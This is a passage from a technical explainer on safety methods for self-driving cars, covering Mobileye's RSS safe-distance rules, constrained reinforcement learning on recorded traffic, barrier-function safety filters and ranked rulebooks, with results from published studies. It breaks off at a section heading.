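Once a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires each driver to make a "proper response". A car following another must accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. Cars that were side by side must instead stop moving towards each other.

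The proof that a car following these rules never hits the one in front is by induction. It shows that the car starts out safe and that each safe moment leads to another. The car begins at rest and may not set off until the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes too short, the gap at the first moment this happens equals the safe distance, which by definition is long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The car brakes until either the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe distance before it moves. Either way, it returns to a safe situation without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes too short.

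With many vehicles around, the car works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit, which works because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the longitudinal part with a computer-checked proof and derived program code for which the proof still holds.

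The safety proof does not depend on how the driving policy works. While distances are safe, the rules allow a neural network to take any action, and the proof applies even if nobody understands the network's decisions. Engineers can also retrain the network without proving the rules again.

### Choosing the numbers

The proof holds only if people's behaviour and the car's braking stay within the chosen values. The safe distance is sensitive to those values, and the table shows how it changes when one value is varied at a time.

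| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

In the last row, every vehicle ahead is treated as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different values for human and computer drivers, and for dry and icy roads. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, also describes RSS as a "technology-neutral performance benchmark for regulators".

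The engineering association IEEE took up part of the idea in its P2846 project, which Iberraken and Adouane describe as an effort to define a formal mathematical model for the decisions of automated vehicles. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, only lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about how other road users may move, such as how hard they might brake. It leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024). *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard neither prescribes how the automated vehicle itself should behave nor includes a procedure for checking conformity. Two vehicles that conform to it could still collide with each other.

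*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recorded traffic to derive limits for four kinds of situation, choosing values that drivers exceed at a known, low rate. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. If the limit for hard braking covers 99.9 per cent of braking events, the safety proof does not apply to the remaining one in a thousand.

### As a reward, a constraint or a runtime check

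In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) turned RSS into a dense reward. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, at no more than 6 metres a second. A policy lost points for entering a zone around another vehicle or an obstacle, with the zone's size based partly on RSS distances. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depended instead on the time left before a collision. The table compares the reward with and without its risk term. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

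| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with | Left the road, without → with | Reached the goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The collision rate fell by 21 percentage points on average, but the policies left the road more often, which offset between 38 and 54 per cent of that improvement. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. When the safe distance is part of the reward, the policy can trade it for progress, and a policy that still crashes in a fifth of its runs has lost the RSS guarantee.

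The RSS guarantee can hold when the planner treats RSS as a constraint. The proper response to each neighbour limits how the car may accelerate, and the planner picks the best path within all the limits. These limits have to apply at every step, because the proof would not hold if only the average number of violations were capped.

A runtime check can also preserve the guarantee, but only if nothing can override it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a test in which the check could be overridden. The researchers added RSS to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, without retraining it, and ran both versions once on each of 160 simulated routes. Half of the routes contained situations unlike those in the training data. With RSS, the average driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for violations, rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.8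 to 55.6 per cent (from 102 routes to 89).

This test measured a weakened form of RSS, because RSS could only propose braking. The car braked only if that plan outscored the planner's own path on a scale that included progress as well as safety. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the planner's path scored higher when RSS first proposed braking, and the car later hit the animals. In another scene, RSS braking prevented a collision with a pedestrian.

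It also suggests that a veto is not enough, because a car that can only brake can get stuck. When the same researchers tried a different check that could reject the planner's paths, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent. Their full system, which could also reverse or steer around an obstacle, completed 83.8 per cent of the 160 routes. What the car should do after a rejection is also a question for barrier functions and shields, which correct a learned policy's actions too, and for the separate validation layer in Waymo's robotaxis.

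### When the sensors are wrong

RSS calculates distances from what the car perceives, so missed objects and false alarms can both lead to a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer with three separate sensing systems, based for example on cameras, radar and laser. The car treats a situation as dangerous when at least two of them do. If each system makes a given type of serious error with probability p, the chance that the combined system makes either type is at most

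6·c·p²

where c measures how far the errors coincide and equals 1 when they are independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000 per hour, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the team's target of one in a billion. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to test each system, instead of a billion.

The saving depends on c. If two systems always failed together, their joint error rate would be 1 in 100,000, the same as for one. Confirming from driving data that they fail together less than once in a billion hours would again take about a billion hours of driving. The team relies instead on physical reasoning, for instance that bad weather makes a camera miss objects but makes a laser sensor detect objects that aren't there. This reasoning is plausible for weather, but less so for an unusual object that all three systems misinterpret.

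Perception also limited the system in *AutoAgent0*. Its success rate on the full benchmark rose from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent when the researchers gave it the true positions of everything in the scene.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

In dense traffic, a 40-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and each time one does, the car has to slow down again to restore a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people often follow more closely than a strict worst case would allow, but reply that the values in their formula are adjustable and that a computer responds faster and brakes better than a person. Raising b_min to 6 cuts the gap to 22 metres, but the proof then fails on any wet road where the car can't brake that hard. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) objects that a fixed formula does not adapt to the situation as a learned measure could, and proposes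 a learned safety margin that must stay close to a physical formula.

The assumptions can also be too optimistic. A front car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. The front car could also swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead of the rear car. In the worst case from the example, the rear car reaches 21 metres a second before it starts braking. It stops in 38 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but hits the stopped vehicle at about 11 metres a second if it brakes at the required minimum of 4.

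RSS lets the rear car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. When that assumption is wrong, the rear car must swerve if it safely can. If it can't, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be a collision for which neither vehicle is clearly responsible.

Reachability analysis makes such assumptions easier to compare. It calculates which situations can lead to a collision, given what each vehicle might do. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that treats two cars as players in a game. For each starting situation, it computes V, the smallest separation the cars will reach if both play their assigned roles. A negative V means they collide. Different roles produce different definitions of safety.

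| Definition of safety | What the car does | What the other vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Its best to avoid a collision | Its best to cause one |
| Forward reachable sets | Anything physically possible | Anything physically possible |
| Nvidia's Safety Force Field | Any of a set of stopping manoeuvres | Any of a set of stopping manoeuvres |
| RSS | One prescribed braking response | One prescribed braking response |
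| Constant motion | Keeps its speed and steering | Keeps its speed and steering |

If the two cars are assumed to hold their speed of 20 metres a second, a gap of one metre is enough, since cars at equal speeds never meet. Using forward reachable sets over five seconds, with the same limits on acceleration and braking, the gap would have to be 100 metres, because the rear car might accelerate the whole time and cover 125 metres while the front car might stop within 25. The RSS gap is between the two, at 40 metres.

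Leung and colleagues criticise most existing definitions, including RSS, for assigning responsibility too rigidly, though they do not say which is best. They suggest learning the roles from data. In a motorway merge, for example, the analysis could assume more effort from the merging driver than from one already in the lane. Reachability analysis can also treat steering and braking together, whereas RSS handles them separately. However, it needs much more computation, and the amount grows steeply with the number of vehicles.

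### Blame and harm

A car can comply with RSS and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car can keep to a normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

If a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 metres a second (47 kilometres an hour), the car cannot stop in time, because it needs 31 metres with the values from the example. At 9 metres a second it would need only 17 metres. A careful driver who saw a restless child at the kerb might well have slowed down, but RSS does not require this when the car has priority. The fifth rule applies only once the situation is dangerous, when it may be too late. RSS also takes no account of how severe a collision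 would be.

The rules focus on blame because traffic would stop if every car had to guard against everything anyone might do, and because a legal system needs to decide who was at fault. Courts and engineers may still want a finer measure than whether someone broke a rule. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes one based on how much a road user's movements reduce others' options.

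Regulators could also set stricter values near schools, or give pedestrians priority there, as RSS already does on typical residential streets. Because RSS only limits what a car may do, a learned policy can slow down earlier than the rules require, but whether it does so for the child at the kerb depends on its training.

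## Training with a limit on harm: constrained reinforcement learning on recorded traffic

Mobileye's rules restrict a policy from outside. Engineers can also cap, during training, the average harm a policy may cause while it collects reward. The designer then chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of a penalty for each crash, which was far too low in most of the reward functions Knox and colleagues checked.

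### A budget for collisions

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, with its situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. A CMDP adds a cost c, which counts harm separately from the reward, and a budget κ. The aim is to find a policy that will

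maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ

Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the discount γ, the expected cost is the average number of collisions per episode (one simulated drive), so a budget of 0.05 permits an average of one collision in 20 episodes.

A common way to train under a budget is to subtract a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. This weight, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier. If R is the expected reward and C the expected cost, the policy trains to maximise R − λ·(C − κ), and after each round the algorithm updates the weight:

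λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − κ))

The step size η sets how fast the weight changes. With a budget of 0.05 collisions per episode, a measured rate of 0.12 and a step size of 2, the weight rises by 2 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.14. If the weight was 1.00, each collision now subtracts 1.14 points from the policy's reward. If the rate later drops to 0.03, the weight falls by 0.04. The weight settles when the rate matches the budget, or at zero if the policy stays within the budget without any penalty.

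The policy still learns from a collision penalty, but the algorithm sets its size. The designer specifies a maximum crash rate, which a regulator can understand and dispute more easily than a reward weight.

However, the algorithm has to measure that rate. At a true rate of 0.05, 100 episodes contain about five collisions, give or take two, so the measured rate could easily be 0.03 or 0.07. With a budget of one collision in a million episodes, collisions would be too rare to measure the rate from so few episodes. Mobileye's variance argument rests on the same rarity. The weight also reacts late. It keeps rising until the policy is back within the budget, and by then it may be high enough to make the policy too cautious.

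### Five algorithms on recorded streets

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) compares five constrained algorithms on two datasets of real traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. Each dataset supplied 5,000 scenarios for training and 1,000 for testing. The scenarios ran in MetaDrive, an open simulator, with other road users that could react to the car.

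The policy controlled acceleration and steering using simulated laser readings with a range of 50 metres, the car's state and the next ten points on its route. It earned a point for each metre of progress and lost points for pointing the wrong way or straying from the centre of the lane. Reaching the destination earned 10 points, and ending the drive any other way lost 5. The separate cost was 2 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 2 for leaving the road.

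The algorithms enforce the budget in different ways:

- PPO-Lagrangian uses the self-adjusting penalty.
- TRPO-PID also takes account of the current excess and its trend when it sets the penalty weight, which reduces overshooting.
- CPO makes small changes to the policy and chooses each one so that the predicted cost stays within the budget.
- OnCRPO improves the reward while the policy is within the budget and switches to reducing the cost when it is not.
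- P3O adds a penalty with a fixed weight that applies only above the budget.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each algorithm with and without an extra input, a forecast of how soon the next collision or road departure would come. After each drive, the software labels every moment with the number of steps until the next cost, up to 60. A second network learns to predict that number, and the policy receives the prediction along with the sensor readings. The reward and the cost are the same with or without the forecast.

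The table shows results without and with the forecast. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change, for better or worse.

| Algorithm | Success, Waymo | Cost, Waymo | Success, nuPlan | Cost, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82%* | 2.00 → 1.52* | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90%* | 2.03 → 1.54* | 72% → 66%* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92%* | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71%* | 2.49 → 5.17* |
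| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60* | 92% → 74%* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25* | 78% → 85%* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

The forecast lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and raised the success rate in six. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. With TRPO-PID on nuPlan, more cars arrived but the cost doubled.

All the policies were far from safe. A replay of the human drivers had an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenarios, and the best learned policy's cost was seven times as high. Keswani and Bhattacharyya don't state the budget they set, so readers can't tell from the figures whether any policy stayed within it.

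The cost also combines two kinds of harm, collisions and road departures. With the forecast, TRPO-PID left the road in 12 per cent of Waymo scenarios instead of 36 per cent, yet its total cost rose slightly. The policy may have left the road less often but collided more, which a single limit on the total permits. Designers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, or by ranking the rules, as in Rulebooks.

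### How large the improvements were

For PPO-Lagrangian on the Waymo data, Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes of 0.85 for success and 0.78 for cost, and they count 0.5 or more as large. The effect size is the test statistic divided by √n, and they give n as 1,000, the number of scenarios. But success is a yes-or-no outcome, so with n = 1,000 a gain of nine percentage points can't produce an effect size above about 0.3. The 0.85 does make sense if n counts only the scenarios in which the two versions had different outcomes. It would then mean that about 98 scenarios changed from failure to success and 8 changed the other way, which is a consistent improvement of moderate size.

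The significance tests compare scenarios, not training runs. Each algorithm had only four runs, so another round of training might change the ranking.

### Noisy sensors and unfamiliar cities

The forecast helped most clearly when the sensors were unreliable. The researchers added random errors to the laser readings and tested each policy on 500 Waymo scenarios per noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise, but with the forecast it stayed below 3 at every level. The forecast also made CPO's steering and acceleration vary less when the noise was a tenth of the sensor range, or about five metres. Rain or glare can distort many readings in the same direction, which may be harder to cope with than random errors. Keswani and Bhattacharyya leave tests of those conditions for later work.

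They also took policies trained on one dataset and tested them on the other. Without the forecast, TRPO-PID trained on Waymo had a cost of 1.15 on Waymo scenarios and 9.70 on nuPlan. OnCRPO trained on nuPlan had a cost of 1.56 on nuPlan and 7.61 on Waymo. The cost limit applies to the traffic used in training, so a policy that meets it in one city may exceed it in another.

Training on Waymo's busier scenes, which averaged 85 vehicles compared with 52 in nuPlan, sometimes transferred well. On nuPlan, CPO with the forecast had a lower cost when trained on Waymo than when trained on nuPlan itself (0.86 against 1.33) and succeeded more often (83 against 78 per cent).

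Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast for safety-critical use, because the forecast lowered the cost in all four combinations of training and test data. But in the two transfer tests, the policy covered only 37 and 52 per cent of the route with the forecast, compared with 73 and 74 per cent without it. The cost per scenario fell by 58 and 44 per cent in these tests, while the cost per unit of distance fell by only about a fifth in each.

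### What an average leaves open

If a cyclist appears in 5 per cent of episodes, a policy that hits every cyclist and nothing else still meets a limit of 0.05 collisions per episode on average. The limit also applies to the finished policy, so it offers little protection during training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, note that constrained training does not necessarily prevent single hazardous actions early on, before the algorithm has learned to estimate danger.

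One response is to score a policy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Suppose a cautious policy earns 80 points on every trip, while a hasty one earns 90 on 95 trips out of 100 and loses 50 on each of the five where it crashes. The hasty policy has the higher average, 83, but its worst 25 trips average (5 × −50 + 20 × 90)/25 = 62, so the cautious policy has the higher CVaR.

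CVaR has less effect on very rare crashes. If the hasty policy crashes once in 1,000 trips, its worst quarter still averages 89.4 and the policy still wins. Averaging over the worst quarter gives a rare crash only four times as much weight, a small correction when the original penalty is thousands of times too low. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tried different shares and settled on the worst quarter. With a much smaller share, the policy treated ordinary situations as dangerous and the car froze.

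*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the budget for the whole drive and adds a limit on the next five steps. A separate network predicts whether the car will stay out of dangerous states over those steps, judged by measures such as speed and time to collision. Each limit has its own weight, which adjusts automatically. On 20 unfamiliar simulated maps, the policy reached its destination in 91 per cent of drives at an average cost of 1.31, where each collision or lane departure added 1. PPO-Lagrangian reached it in 63 per cent at an average cost of 2.56. The short-term limit is still a penalty, and it depends on a network whose predictions can be wrong. A rival method had lower costs at roundabouts and junctions, partly because other cars hit Hu and colleagues' more cautious vehicle as it waited to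 give way.

### Counting injuries instead of collisions

Neither a tail average nor a short-term limit takes account of how badly people are hurt unless the reward or cost does. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, defined the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. They estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve:

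H = 1/(1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − cₐ))

The constants c₀, c₁ and cₐ come from earlier research. The variable Δv is a road user's effective collision speed, which is the relative speed of the two parties multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres a second, Δv is 9.4 for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car. The collision therefore adds far more risk for the cyclist than for the car's passengers.

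The cost combined the average risk to everyone involved, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone might suffer. Li and Okhrin trained policies on 1,300 Waymo scenarios with a Lagrange multiplier and tested them on 75 others. A policy trained on an ordinary driving reward, which included collision penalties, imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users. Adding the severity-weighted cost to the reward as a plain penalty reduced this risk to 0.158, and using the cost as a constraint with the tightest budget reduced it to 0.071. In one scene, the constrained policy stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the other policies tried to squeeze past.

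Tightening the limit reduced risk only when the algorithm could learn to meet it. When Li and Okhrin lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.6, the risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.071 with their full system but rose from 0.166 to 0.213 with a version that had no memory of earlier time steps. Risk was close to zero at most moments, so the full system also replayed the rare risky moments more often during training. Without the extra replay, the policy had trouble learning to meet the limit.

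The test used the same risk formula as the training, so it can't show whether the formula predicts real injuries. Li and Okhrin also assumed perfect perception.

### Correcting each action

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft constraints, which limit the total cost of a drive, from hard constraints, which apply to every action. Under a hard constraint, software checks each action before the car carries it out. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes three techniques. Action masking limits the policy's choices to verified actions. A shield replaces an unsafe action with a verified one, such as full braking. Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which engineers often calculate with a control barrier function.

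A barrier function h measures a safety margin. It is positive in safe situations, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Take a car that must stay at least two seconds behind the one in front. If g is the gap in metres and v the car's speed, the margin is

h = g − 2v

The gap changes at the rate u − v, where u is the front car's speed, and the car's own speed changes at its acceleration a. The margin therefore changes at the rate

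dh/dt = u − v − 2a

The barrier condition lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so dh/dt ≥ −k·h for some positive constant k. When the margin reaches zero it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts with a positive margin never goes below zero. Combining the two expressions gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ (u − v + k·h)/2

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 44 metres behind a car travelling at 15, and k = 0.5. The margin is 4 metres and the acceleration limit is (−5 + 2)/2 = −1.5 metres per second squared. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the filter makes the car brake at 1.5 instead, because that is the nearest action that meets the condition. With a gap of 60 metres, the limit is 2.5 and the filter leaves the proposed acceleration unchanged.

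On a real road, the filter needs a condition for each neighbour and each road edge. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceleration and steering that meet all these conditions with the least change to the proposed action.

### What the guarantee assumes

The condition can require harder braking than the car is capable of. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second comes round a bend and finds a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. The margin is zero, and the condition requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at only 8, no action satisfies the condition, even though the car could stop within 25 metres.

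Xu and colleagues call such conditions myopic because they cover only the next step. Their method predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route, and uses the smallest margin during the braking. The filter allows an action only if a safe stop remains possible afterwards, so it always has a safe action to choose at the next step. Mobileye's safe-distance formula is based on similar reasoning.

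Their proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and that a collision is still avoidable at the start and whenever another vehicle appears. It also assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes by radio without delay, but ordinary drivers don't broadcast their routes. Li and colleagues' filter doesn't need radio because they assume that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. That assumption is least reliable when one of those vehicles brakes or swerves.

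The filter also needs accurate measurements. In the following example, a sensor that overestimates the 44-metre gap by 4 metres doubles the apparent margin, so the filter sets braking at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 1.5.

### Learning behind a filter

Xu and colleagues warn that a policy relying on a filter keeps proposing unsafe actions. Training can even reinforce this behaviour. For example, the policy may propose accelerating towards another car, and the filter may brake in time to prevent a crash. An algorithm that attributes the safe outcome to the proposed action then learns that accelerating towards another car is harmless. The algorithm should therefore record the action the car actually took, or penalise the policy when the filter has to correct it.

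Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence gradually. In their system, an already trained policy takes over when the learner's recent cost is too high, and it intervenes less as the learner improves. In simulated motorway traffic, the learner's crash rate was 75 per cent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its average speed was 7 per cent higher.

The barrier condition can also supply the reward. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did not change the policy's actions but subtracted points in proportion to how badly each action violated the condition, up to a maximum. In the following example, the proposal to accelerate makes dh/dt + k·h equal to −5 when it should be at least zero, so the policy loses points while the gap is still 44 metres. In a simulated junction for model-sized vehicles, this reward produced better policies than penalties based on distance or time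 to collision, but like any other reward, it does not guarantee safety.

Xu and colleagues combined these uses by putting the barrier into the reward for early training, then using it as a filter during further training on new maps and while driving. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, their policies had a median travel time 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers' and no collisions over 115 kilometres. That distance alone shows only that the collision rate is probably below one per 38 kilometres, so the case for safety depends on the proof and its assumptions.

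### When the filter is too strict

Li and colleagues tested a barrier filter at simulated junctions without traffic lights. They trained five networks to predict the range of possible rewards, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed and how widely their predictions spread. The filter was stricter when uncertainty was higher. In the table, a violation is a drive that ended in a collision or a serious breach of traffic rules, and a frozen car is one that ran out of time without making enough progress.

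| Method | Reached goal | Froze | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (SAC) | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| CVaR, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed barrier filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| CVaR with adjustable filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The Lagrange multiplier reduced violations by about two-fifths compared with ordinary RL, but more cars froze. The fixed filter reduced violations much further, mostly by keeping the car almost stationary. This also held back learning, because a car that hardly moves collects little experience of crossing junctions. The adjustable filter let the car drive, with almost the same violation rate as the fixed filter.

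The adjustable filter, however, provides only part of the guarantee. It loosens the condition when the networks are confident, though they could all be wrong, and the margin may then keep shrinking after it reaches zero. Even the fixed filter did not eliminate violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that limits on braking and steering can leave the filter with no safe action, and plan to address this in later work.

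When the car turned left across oncoming vehicles in denser traffic, the violation rate rose to 7.9 per cent with the adjustable filter and to 23.1 per cent with the Lagrange multiplier.

All these results come from simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly more realistic setup, a virtual-reality simulator that included a human driver. But the software gave the policy the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, so the policy was never exposed to sensor errors.

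## Rulebooks: ranking the rules of the road for a learner

A barrier filter can run out of safe actions, and a single cost budget lets a policy trade one kind of harm for another. Ranking the rules addresses both problems. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, ranked rules in a rulebook. If every available path breaks some rule, the car still has a best choice because it gives priority to the most important rules.

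### Scores and ranks

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible course of events a violation score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. Censi and colleagues advise designers to think about what the car should do once it has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule that scores 1 for any speeding gives the car no reason to slow down again after it has exceeded the limit, but scoring the time spent above the limit does. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when a crash is certain.

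Under the ranking, plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more seriously than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more seriously than x does. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is lexicographic order. The planner compares the plans' scores on the top rule and moves down the list only to settle a tie.

### A van in the lane

Suppose a parked van blocks most of the lane, and its driver is unloading it on the side where traffic passes. An autonomous car can squeeze past within its lane, cross the solid line when there is a gap in oncoming traffic, or stay behind the van.

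| Rule, highest rank first | Squeeze through | Cross the line | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 2 metres from people on foot (metres short) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not cross a solid line (seconds across it) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Do not lose time (seconds lost) | 2 | 20 | 60 |

Squeezing through scores worst on the top rule, so it ranks last whatever its other scores. The other two plans tie on that rule, but crossing the line scores better than staying behind the van on the second rule, which is to avoid getting stuck. The car therefore crosses the solid line, although both alternatives would have obeyed the rule against crossing it. If the designer had ranked that rule above the one against getting stuck, the car would stay behind the van.

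A weighted sum can give a different answer. Suppose the car gets 20 penalty points for each metre of missing clearance, 30 for staying blocked, and 1 for each second across the line or lost. Squeezing past the driver totals 18 + 2 = 20 points and crossing the line totals 4 + 20 = 24, so the car squeezes past. If the clearance penalty rises to 50 points a metre, squeezing past totals 47 and the car crosses the line. But if heavier traffic then makes it wait 45 seconds for a gap, crossing totals 49 and the car squeezes past again. With any finite weight on clearance, a long enough delay will justify passing too close to a person, which no delay can do under the ranking.

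### Leaving some rules unranked

A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. Suppose "keep a metre from parked vehicles" and "stay in your lane" both rank below "don't get stuck", but neither outranks the other. One path stays in the lane but passes a parked van at 40 centimetres, and another leaves a full metre but crosses the lane boundary. These paths are incomparable, because each is better on one of the two rules and they do equally well on every higher rule.

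Censi and colleagues consider an incomplete ranking useful because a regulator can fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. A planner still has to choose a path, so developers add priorities until the ranking is complete. In a test with the planner for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe, ranking clearance above lane keeping produced a path across the lane boundary. With the priorities reversed, the path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to a stationary vehicle.

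Censi and colleagues proved that developers can extend a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already established: by ranking two unranked rules, by merging rules of equal rank (a weighted sum is allowed here), or by adding a rule at the bottom. Adding a rule higher up can reverse one, which is awkward because a forgotten safety rule seldom belongs at the bottom.

### Training perception on the consequences of its mistakes

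Standard training does not distinguish between a detector's harmless errors, such as mistaking a distant parked lorry for a bus, and errors that can cause a crash, such as missing the car in front. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, used rulebook scores to weight errors by their effect on the whole vehicle.

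They started with Pix2Seq, a network that describes each object in a camera image with five symbols, four for the edges of a box around it and one for its class. For reinforcement learning, they treated the image as the situation and the detections as the action. A hand-written controller used the detections to set the car's acceleration, and the CARLA simulator worked out what happened next. Four rules then scored the true events:

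- collision, scored by the square of the car's speed on contact;
- clearance, scored by the shortfall from a version of Mobileye's safe distance;
- unnecessary braking when the road ahead was clear;
- lack of progress when the road ahead was clear.

The controller breaks none of these rules when perception is perfect and a few assumptions about traffic hold, so the team could attribute violations to perception errors. The learner needed only the scores, so the controller and simulator did not have to be differentiable.

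When a wrong detection led to a violation, training substituted the correct answer and weighted that correction by the violation score for the rest of the drive. An error that ends in a collision at 10 metres a second gets a weight of at least 100 from the collision rule alone. A harmless error gets zero. The team compared this rulebook reward with an ordinary reward for accurate detection, and with a mixture of the two:

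r = β·r_detection + (1 − β)·r_rulebook

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Each version trained for 20 rounds of five ten-second drives in clear weather, or about 17 minutes of simulated driving. The tests used a different map, in clear weather and in fog. Lower violation scores are better.

| Measure | Detection reward | Rulebook reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision score, clear | 42.8 | 25.1 | 45.7 |
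| Total violation score, clear | 105.6 | 76.5 | 102.3 |
| Collision score, fog | 303.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 |
| Total violation score, fog | 479.3 | 129.4 | 164.0 |
| Accuracy on objects covered by the rules, clear | 54% | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear | 66% | 58% | 68% |

In fog, the rulebook reward cut the collision score by 84 per cent. The gain in clear weather was smaller, and the mixture did slightly worse on collisions than the detection reward. Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

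The rules covered only objects ahead in the car's own lane, which explains why the rulebook reward improved accuracy on those objects and reduced it on others in clear weather. A child on the kerb would not affect this reward until she stepped into the lane. The controller also could not steer, so the experiment did not test errors that matter only when a car swerves or changes lane.

Fan and colleagues used the rules without their ranking and added up the scores, so their reward has the weakness of any weighted sum. The mathematics of training makes it easy to see why they left out the ranking.

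### Why a strict ranking is hard to optimise

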